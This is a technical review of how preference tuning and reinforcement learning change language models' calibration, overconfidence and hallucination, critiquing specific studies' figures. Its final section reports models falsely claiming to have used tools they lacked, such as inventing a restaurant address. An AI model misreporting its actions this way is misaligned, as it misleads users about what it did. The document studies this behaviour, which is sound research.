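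Further SFT worked better on these questions, and it also transferred to ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark outside the training data. ECE there fell from 0.12–0.13 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose slightly. GPT-4 preferred the repaired models' replies to the originals' 47% to 62% of the time. Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, changed by no more than 0.6 points. The models could therefore lose much of their overconfidence on exam questions and keep most of the gains from preference tuning.

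The study by Xiao and colleagues is better evidence about how to repair overconfidence than about what causes it, because SFT on exam questions could fix overconfidence from any source. They also chose the models for their poor calibration, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was already decent.

Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions. They call this calibration, but AUROC measures how well the uncertainty scores rank correct answers against incorrect ones. The chat model had also been through SFT, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect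 of RLHF.

When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731, which closed nearly half the gap with the base model. The base model's AUROC barely changed. They conclude that post-training may make a model overfit to the exact wording of a prompt, but sharpening the answer probabilities would have a similar effect. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. Raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and renormalizing gives 0.62 and 0.38. The difference between the wordings grows from 0.10 to about 0.25 without any new sensitivity to language.

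The released checkpoint series isolate the DPO stage better than these comparisons do, and both the Mistral series and Tülu 3 became more overconfident at that step. The controlled DPO run in *Know When You're Wrong* had the opposite result, but it started from a model that was already overconfident.

### Reward models that favour confident answers

Overconfidence can also come from reward models that give higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added random confidence scores to pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test of reward models. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when its stated confidence was 7 to 10 than when it was 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the reward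 models rated the worse answer higher far more often than they had without the confidence scores. A DPO model showed the same bias when the researchers used its probabilities as rewards.

They then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. One run used ordinary prompts. In two others, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the model to state its confidence. One of these two runs used a corrected reward model, which they had fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on the better answers and low confidence on the worse ones. The results below are for stated confidence when the model answered without a chain of thought.

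| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 41.1% | 0.461 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 46.5% | 0.425 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 44.1% | 0.548 |
| The same prompts, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 47.0% | 0.399 |

The last two runs used the same algorithm and the same kind of prompts but different reward models, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the reward model's bias made the model overstate its confidence. If the model trained with the uncorrected reward model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have been close to 100% on both datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.51, so that confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

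Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but the results in their table are mixed. ECE fell in nine of the 12 tests of Llama 3 8B. In Mistral 7B without a chain of thought, it rose in five of six tests, by at most 0.017. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's average stated confidence seems to have risen only from about 93% to 94%, while its accuracy rose by nearly five points. The SFT model was already so overconfident that PPO could raise its confidence only slightly, and the higher accuracy reduced ECE.

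The reward models' bias toward high confidence scores may not reflect what human raters want. Preference datasets rarely include numerical confidence scores, so few raters can have preferred a stated confidence of 9 to one of 2. The reward models may have generalised from a preference for assertive wording, or from some other difference between good and bad answers.

### Loss and taste

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. It compared the two measures only after training, so it does not show that RLHF improved either one. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the better calibrated measure in open models on multiple-choice questions. In Olmo 2, though, stated confidence became better calibrated after SFT while token probabilities became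 worse.

Leng and colleagues' experiment suggests a possible explanation. PPO with ordinary prompts barely changed the model's stated confidence, but confidence rose nearly to its maximum when the prompts asked the model to state it. If most preference data include no requests for a percentage, training can sharpen the token probabilities of answers with little direct effect on the numbers a model states.

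The RLHF loss produces sharpening separately from any effect of the raters' taste. It does so even when the starting model is calibrated and the raters are perfectly accurate, as the example of answers A and B shows. Developers could limit sharpening with a larger β, fewer passes or a different loss, but more careful raters wouldn't remove it.

Raters' preferences determine which answers and wordings gain probability. The earlier model hedges 30% of its answers about poets' birthplaces and gives its preferred town a probability of 0.4. If raters dislike hedging and an unhedged answer earns 2β more reward, the share of hedged answers falls to 5%. The town's probability can stay at 0.4, so the model sounds more certain while its token calibration for the fact itself is unchanged. For a fixed reward gap, a larger β would weaken this effect, but reversing it would require different judgments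 from the raters.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues reduced models' false claims by using DPO to train them on pairs of their own answers, ranked by estimated factual accuracy. Such training can still harm calibration. In the example with perfect raters, the share of false answers falls from 48% to 40% as the probability of A approaches 1, while the model's ECE rises from 0 to 0.40.

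## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers does to confidence

In RLVR, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier example, the model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the rest. The average reward rises steadily with *q*, the probability that the model answers A, as it did in preference tuning with perfect raters. The KL penalty kept *q* below 1 in that case, but RLVR developers often make the penalty tiny or leave it out. With β = 0.001, the optimal odds of A are e²⁰⁰ times the reference model's odds, so the penalty has practically no effect.

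The best policy is then to always answer A. All the model's samples agree, which amounts to 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time, so the ECE equals the error rate of 0.40. If a chain of thought helped the model separate the two groups of questions and get 95% of them right, the ECE would be only 0.05, even with all samples agreeing on each question. Sharpening therefore harms calibration much more on problems the model can't reliably solve than on those it nearly always can.

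Real training can stop far from this optimum. In Olmo 3's RL-Zero series, for example, the outputs kept most of the base model's diversity.

### How GRPO updates a model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and reinforces answers that do better than predicted. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic.

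The model first writes a group of *G* answers, and the checker gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards vary. The advantages for a group of 16 answers are as follows.

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
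|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

Finally, training changes the network to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the quantity to maximise for each question as

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

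The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. After training on the batch, the model writes new answers and the process repeats.

The reward doesn't depend on how confident the model was. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that nothing in the RLVR objective makes a confident error less likely. This is slightly too strong, because a wrong answer loses probability whenever the same group contains a right one. But if the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, there is an 85% chance that every answer in a group of 16 samples repeats it. All the advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Log loss, by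 contrast, is largest when the model gives the right answer a very low probability.

### Rising confidence in Qwen3 8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, using groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Qwen's developers had already post-trained this model, and it ran without its long reasoning mode. The model's average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

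The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems. Overconfidence error is their version of ECE that leaves out underconfident groups.

| Measure | Token probabilities, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

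Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR made calibration worse, citing a rise in overconfidence error from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute these figures to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, but the figures match the averages over all five sets. On AIME 2024 alone, overconfidence error rose from 0.431 to 0.505. Average ECE fell, which can happen when accuracy rises, and the overconfidence error of stated confidence also fell.

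The sizes of these changes are not reliable. Overconfidence error adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, but the reported value after GRPO is. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 42.5% after GRPO, so an average confidence of 0.98 would require an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper's table lists 0.370.

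It is also unclear what the reported confidence scores measure. The paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of every token in a response, but a 1,000-token solution could only reach 0.88 if its token probabilities averaged about 0.9999. The scores may instead be per-token averages, or cover only the final answer.

The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret because AUROC doesn't require the confidence score to be a true probability. In the same study, however, GRPO training on programming problems raised the AUROC of the model's confidence on all three programming benchmarks, on one of them from 0.659 to 0.788.

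The starting model was overconfident, so this experiment does not show how RLVR affects a calibrated one. The GRPO run in *Know When You're Wrong* also started from an overconfident Qwen3 model, and ECE fell slightly too. In Tülu 3, by contrast, high-confidence errors on factual questions increased at the RLVR step.

### Does the reward require collapse?

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR. They claim that without an explicit reward for variety, any optimal policy gives a single response a probability of 1. They argue that the average reward is a linear function of the response probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible probability distributions, where one response has all the probability.

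A model can maximize its average reward by putting all its probability on one response, but other distributions may do equally well. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one using algebra and one using geometry. A model that always writes the algebraic solution gets an average reward of 1, and so does a model that splits its probability evenly between the two. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses is optimal. Their proof therefore shows that collapsing onto one response is an optimum, but not that training must end there.

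Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that all these distributions are equally good under the RLVR reward, then explain why GRPO tends to collapse anyway. Suppose the model writes the algebraic solution 50% of the time, the geometric one 30% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A group of 16 then contains about eight algebraic solutions and five geometric ones. Every right answer in the group has the same advantage, so the algebraic solution gains more only because it appears more often. Its lead grows, so it appears even more often in later groups.

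A correct solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of such groups. In the rest, it gets no direct reinforcement and can lose probability as the common solutions become more likely. The process stops when every sampled answer is right, because all the advantages are then zero.

To test this explanation, Lochab and colleagues used a toy model that chose from a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. GRPO concentrated the probability on whichever correct output was most probable at the start. When all the outputs started equally probable, the correct output it concentrated on depended on chance differences in sampling.

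Collapsing onto one correct solution doesn't make a model overconfident. If the algebraic and geometric solutions end in the same number, the model's final answers agree as often after the collapse as before. The model assigns a higher probability to the full text of the solution it keeps, but that solution is correct.

Ma and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a network's outputs change gradually as its input changes, so near-certainty on a training question carries over to similar new questions, some of which have different answers. This is plausible, but they do not prove that it happens. The 60/40 example shows more directly how the reward can cause overconfidence. The only optimal policy there is to always answer A, which is overconfident because the model can't tell which questions have B as the answer.

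### When the reward is proper

GRPO can also cause overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a binary outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, which is log loss with the sign reversed and therefore proper.

They first used a toy model, a table of adjustable probabilities for 20 categories of invented events. They then trained Qwen3 4B to predict whether, in real gene-editing experiments, suppressing one gene would strongly affect the activity of certain others. They compared PPO, GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation, and RLOO, a simpler algorithm that also compares answers within a group.

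| Algorithm | Advantage of an answer | ECE, toy model | ECE, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward minus the critic's prediction | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| RLOO | Reward minus the mean reward of the other answers | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| GRPO without scaling | Reward minus the group's mean | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| GRPO | Reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation | 0.239 | 0.292 |

With standard GRPO, the toy model gave the highest probability available, 0.99, to every category of event that happened more than half the time, and the lowest, 0.01, to every other category. Its predictions were right 75% of the time, which explains its ECE of 0.24. Accuracy was about the same with all four algorithms, at 75% for the toy model and 67–68% for Qwen3 4B.

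To see why scaling has this effect, suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model outputs "70%" in half its answers and "90%" in the other half.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "90%" | Standard deviation | Scaled advantage of "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | 0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | 0.55 | −1 |

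The average reward is −0.61 for "70%" and −0.76 for "90%", so the honest answer, "70%", scores better. But after scaling, "90%" gains 1 when the event happens and loses 1 when it doesn't, for an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. GRPO therefore makes "90%" more common. The large penalty for a confident mistake also raises the standard deviation of the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. If the choice were between "90%" and "99%", the same calculation would favour "99%".

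In this experiment, the poor calibration came from GRPO's scaling, not from reinforcement learning in general. The two GRPO variants used the same model, data and reward, and differed only in the scaling. PPO and RLOO, which are also reinforcement learning methods, both produced well-calibrated models. Clipping doesn't explain the result, since changing the clipping limits barely affected calibration in the toy model.

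The result for Qwen3 4B may overstate the damage in practice. Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO at the same late checkpoint as the other algorithms to see where it would end up. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, so a developer monitoring it would probably have stopped training sooner.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, found the same problem in a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which they trained to search the news and forecast events such as policy decisions. They used two proper rewards, the log score and a score based on squared error. With either reward, scaling made the probabilities worse by both scores but barely changed how often the model's top forecast was right.

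They also extended the theory to events with more than two outcomes. In large groups, scaling has roughly the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of that outcome's rewards, then rescaling the results to add up to one. In the 70% example, training would push the model toward a probability of about 0.91. With several outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another, but in their runs it made the model too confident.

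### Removing the scaling from ordinary RLVR

Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem when the reward only marks answers as right or wrong. In the 60/40 example, a large group's rewards have a standard deviation of √(*q*(1 − *q*)) whether A or B is right, so dividing by it changes the size of the updates but not their average direction. With or without the division, *q* rises towards 1. PPO and RLOO would also raise *q*, because they maximise the same average reward.

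*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already raised a different objection to the scaling, that it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates these weights for large groups. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, scaling multiplies the value of a small improvement by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). An improvement from 1% therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement from 50%. With or without scaling, the reward is highest when the model always answers correctly.

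In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence that scaling isn't the cause here. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B using GRPO without scaling or a KL penalty. For each question, they sampled several answers, used average token probability as the model's confidence in each, and computed the AUROC of that confidence across the answers. As training continued, accuracy rose but the average AUROC steadily fell. They did not report ECE because average token probability does not estimate the chance that an answer is right.

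They also offer a mathematical explanation. On average, their version of GRPO widens the gap in average log probability between right and wrong answers. Widening that gap by 0.1 earns the same credit whether the right answer is already far ahead or still behind, so the average gap can grow while many pairs remain in the wrong order. This proves that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve AUROC, but not that AUROC must fall. The evidence for a decline comes from the experiments.

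The cause of overconfidence in models trained with GRPO depends on the reward, so a claim that GRPO makes models overconfident needs to specify which reward was used. If the model states probabilities and the reward is a proper scoring rule, the overconfidence comes from GRPO's standard-deviation scaling of advantages, and removing that scaling largely restores calibration. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong itself favours overconfidence on questions where the model can't determine the answer.

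### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* showed that RLVR also affects confidence differently before and after the chain of thought. Its three models started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and trained on the same pool of mathematics problems. The SFT model learned from correct solutions by a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The reinforcement learning model used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The on-policy distillation model generated its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token in them.

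The study measures confidence by how sharply the next-token probabilities peak. It takes the 20 most probable tokens and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 are very improbable, so the average is high.

Before the chain of thought, the researchers used the score for the first token to predict whether the model's most common answer would be right. After the chain of thought, they averaged the score over each of 256 solutions per problem, then compared a vote among all the solutions with a vote among the most confident 10% by this average. The table shows averages over four sets of problems.

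| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement learning model had the worst average AUROC, 0.320. The score was still informative, because the AUROC was below 0.5 on all four sets, which means that the model's first token tended to be more predictable on problems it would fail to solve. Reversing the score would give an average AUROC of 0.68, higher than any other model's. Some of these results depend on very few problems. On AMC 2023, for example, the AUROC was 0.180, but the model failed on only about five of the 40 problems.

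After reasoning, only the reinforcement learning model gained substantially from the confidence filter. Its confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at the start, then diverged as the model followed a particular approach. In the distilled model the order reversed, and confidence became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones later in the text. More than half of the reinforcement learning model's 5.4-point gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, or by between three and four problems out of 30.

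These are ranking results based on a score that isn't a probability, so they don't show whether any of the models was calibrated.

The models also differed in more than their training objectives. SFT and on-policy distillation used a larger model's knowledge, while reinforcement learning used only the checker's verdicts. The comparison therefore shows how three complete training methods differ when the problems and starting model are the same.

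The benefit of filtering seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that GRPO worsened the ranking of answers to the same question. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues measured the probability of the tokens the model wrote, not how sharply the probabilities peaked. The training setup may also matter. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* used a small KL penalty and a small bonus for keeping the token probabilities spread out in its GRPO run, while Wang and colleagues used neither. Computing both scores on the same checkpoints would show whether the choice of score explains the disagreement.

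## Do reasoning models get more facts wrong than their counterparts?

Reasoning models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning usually recall at least as many facts as comparable models that answer directly. But they give more false answers on several tests where the right response is to reject a misconception or admit that a tool is missing. Studies that measured only one of these abilities have reached opposite conclusions. Distilled models do badly on both kinds of test, though they don't always do worse than models trained with reinforcement learning.

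### OpenAI's figures for o1, o3 and o4-mini

The best-known evidence is in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025), which reports results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. The shares of right and wrong answers below come from the card, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of questions answered |
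|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

The accuracy and hallucination rates are most likely shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%, and on PersonQA the two rates add up to 63%, 92% and 84%.

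On that reading, o3 answered about 1.5 times as many PersonQA questions as o1, and the share of its answers that were wrong was 1.4 times as high. Together these doubled the hallucination rate. The higher error rate doesn't mean that o3 recalls fewer facts. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions in every 100 that o1 answered, then it got 12 right and 17 wrong on the other 29 it answered. Those 29 were questions that o1 didn't answer, so they were probably harder than average. Answering more questions could therefore explain the whole difference, which fits OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims overall.

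The comparison can't show which training stage was responsible. All three are reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the table contains no non-reasoning counterpart. The models may also differ in their pretraining, SFT data and other respects. o4-mini is also smaller, and OpenAI expects smaller models to know less about the world. OpenAI leaves the cause of the difference between o1 and o3 to further research.

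### Accuracy after three kinds of training

A month later, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. The models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 TriviaQA questions from memory, and Qwen3 32B marked the answers. The table shows accuracy for the counterpart, then for the reasoning model.

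| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3 32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4 9B → GLM-4-Z1 9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4 32B base → GLM-4-Z1 32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo 7B base → MiMo 7B RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
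| | Qwen2.5 7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| SFT only (distilled) | Qwen2.5 14B → R1-Distill | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B → R1-Distill | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3 14B base → Qwen3 14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

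Yao and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tends to reduce hallucination, while either method alone increases it. But they measured accuracy, which counts "I don't know" the same as a false answer. By that measure, o3 would beat o1 on PersonQA by 59% to 47%, despite hallucinating twice as often. They present DeepSeek-R1's better SimpleQA score and o3's higher hallucination rate as a discrepancy, but a model that answers more questions can easily be more accurate by this measure and also hallucinate more.

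The baselines also differ between the groups. The paper compares the distilled models and those trained only with reinforcement learning against what it lists as base models, but it uses other baselines for three of the four models in the top group. DeepSeek-R1, for example, started from the base version of V3 but is compared with the finished V3 chat model. The Qwen3 32B comparison runs the same weights with and without written reasoning, so it doesn't measure the effect of any training stage. Ordinary post-training may itself reduce accuracy, as it did in one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, so some of the losses in the lower groups might be unrelated to reasoning.

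GLM-4-Z1 32B is the only model in the top group whose counterpart is a base model. It gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 points on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA gain amounts to about 26 questions and could easily be due to chance.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of this research, classes the 12 comparisons as "pipeline-confounded". Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They trained no models, and they call for experiments that control the data, the number of training steps and the settings.

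### Loops, mismatched answers and calibration

Some of the lost accuracy may come from failures in written reasoning rather than from false beliefs. Yao and colleagues describe two such failures. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea. When they asked DeepMath-Zero for a line from the TV series *House of the Dragon*, it repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. One distilled model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, then gave Fred Hager as its answer.

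They used Qwen3 32B to look for both behaviours in the wrong answers of three models. On TriviaQA, it found flaw repetition in 5.8% of wrong answers from GLM-4-Z1 32B, 14.7% from DeepMath-Zero and 17.9% from a distilled Qwen model. Mismatches were rarer, at 1.0%, 4.3% and 1.7% respectively.

These rates limit how much the two behaviours can explain. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and at most 19% of those errors involved either behaviour. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, the two behaviours would account for only about 12 points of its 20-point loss in accuracy. Other failures of format might account for some of the rest, especially in MiMo 7B RL-Zero, whose accuracy fell by 30 points.

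Large-scale forgetting is not an obvious explanation either. Yao and colleagues measured how far each model's weights had moved from its counterpart's. On average, DeepMath-Zero's weights had moved nearly 300 times less than those of GLM-4-Z1 32B, which gained accuracy.

They also measured calibration on TriviaQA, using agreement among ten samples as the measure of confidence. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1 32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, from 0.112 to 0.127 in the distilled Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3 14B.

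The increases in ECE probably have different causes. Qwen3 14B was slightly more accurate than its base model, so its ECE probably rose because it became more confident. DeepMath-Zero's accuracy fell by 20 points, while its ECE rose by only 0.042. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level both before and after training, its average confidence must have fallen by about 16 points, whereas sharpening would have raised it.

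A further experiment, by Yao and colleagues, is harder to trust because its results table seems to contain the wrong numbers. They trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly, and they report that the probes became less accurate in the distilled model and the two models trained only with reinforcement learning. But nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. For MiMo 7B RL-Zero, the reported probe accuracy is 15.5%, although a probe that always predicted the model would be wrong would be right about 84% of the time. The table is therefore not separate evidence that the models lost information about their own uncertainty.

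### More hallucination on other tests

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached a much more negative conclusion the same month. They used TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a test of hallucination in Chinese) and a part of HaluEval in which the model picks the correct answer to a question from two options. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct responses.

| Counterpart → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
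|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct → R1-Distill | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1-Distill | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. Their results for o1 are an exception, since it did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The distilled models' low scores are evidence about SFT on reasoning traces, not about reinforcement learning.

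Some of the scores are also too low to reflect knowledge alone. Random guessing would get about half of the HaluEval questions right, but the distilled models got 12% to 15%. They may often have failed to give their answers in the required format. The 7B comparison has a further problem because DeepSeek built that distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a mathematics model, rather than on the general model used as its counterpart.

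The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats the conflict with Yao and colleagues as an open debate. The conflict is sharpest for DeepSeek-R1, which did better than V3 in one study and worse in the other. Since both studies compared R1 with the same baseline, the difference probably comes from the tests and their scoring. SimpleQA and TriviaQA give credit for recalling an obscure fact but none for declining to answer, while TruthfulQA counts a reply that avoids the question as truthful. A model that recalls more facts but declines less often can therefore improve on SimpleQA while getting worse on TruthfulQA.

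Li and Ng also inspected 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. This does not show that reasoning does more harm than good, because the sample excludes every question on which R1's reasoning corrected a mistake V3 made.

Their theory of the cause, which motivates a reward for factual reasoning steps, has three parts. One is that when right answers are rare, most samples earn no reward and the training signal is noisy. They derive a variance proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and call it extremely high when *p* is small, but this expression peaks at *p* = 0.5 and approaches zero as *p* does. The noise grows only relative to the average signal, reaching about ten times the average at *p* = 0.01. Noisy training could also make a model worse in many ways, and the argument gives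 no particular reason to expect false statements.

They next argue that a model must keep its probabilities spread out to find rare right answers, and that this makes false answers more common. In the measurements of Tülu 3 and Qwen3 8B, however, probabilities became more concentrated during RLVR. Finally, they point out that a model which always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change. This is correct, but it only explains why existing errors survive training, and doesn't explain why training would create new ones.

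### Invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of false claim. They wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with a particular tool, such as a restaurant directory, and withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an unsuitable one. When asked to look up a restaurant with a tool it did not have, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

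The test covers 296 tools. DeepSeek-R1 judged each reply and counted it as a hallucination if the model invented a tool, used the unsuitable one or simply answered the request.

| Model | Version | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| | Distilled from R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| | Instruct, then reinforcement learning on tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
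| | Instruct, then reinforcement learning on tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 10.8% | 33.8% |
| | R1 | 17.6% | 42.6% |

In all eight comparisons of released models or reasoning modes, the reasoning version had the higher rate on both tasks. Some differences are tiny, such as Qwen3 8B's rise from 4.1% to 5.4%, which is about four replies. Others are far too large to be chance, including the same model's rise from 36.2% to 56.8%.

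In the most informative experiment for locating the cause, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO only on GSM8K mathematics problems. As the model's accuracy on the problems improved, its hallucination rate rose on both tool tasks, although the training involved no tools. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can therefore change how a model behaves when it should say that it cannot do something. The experiment used only one model and did not include a comparison model trained on the same problems with SFT, so it doesn't show whether SFT would have had the same effect.

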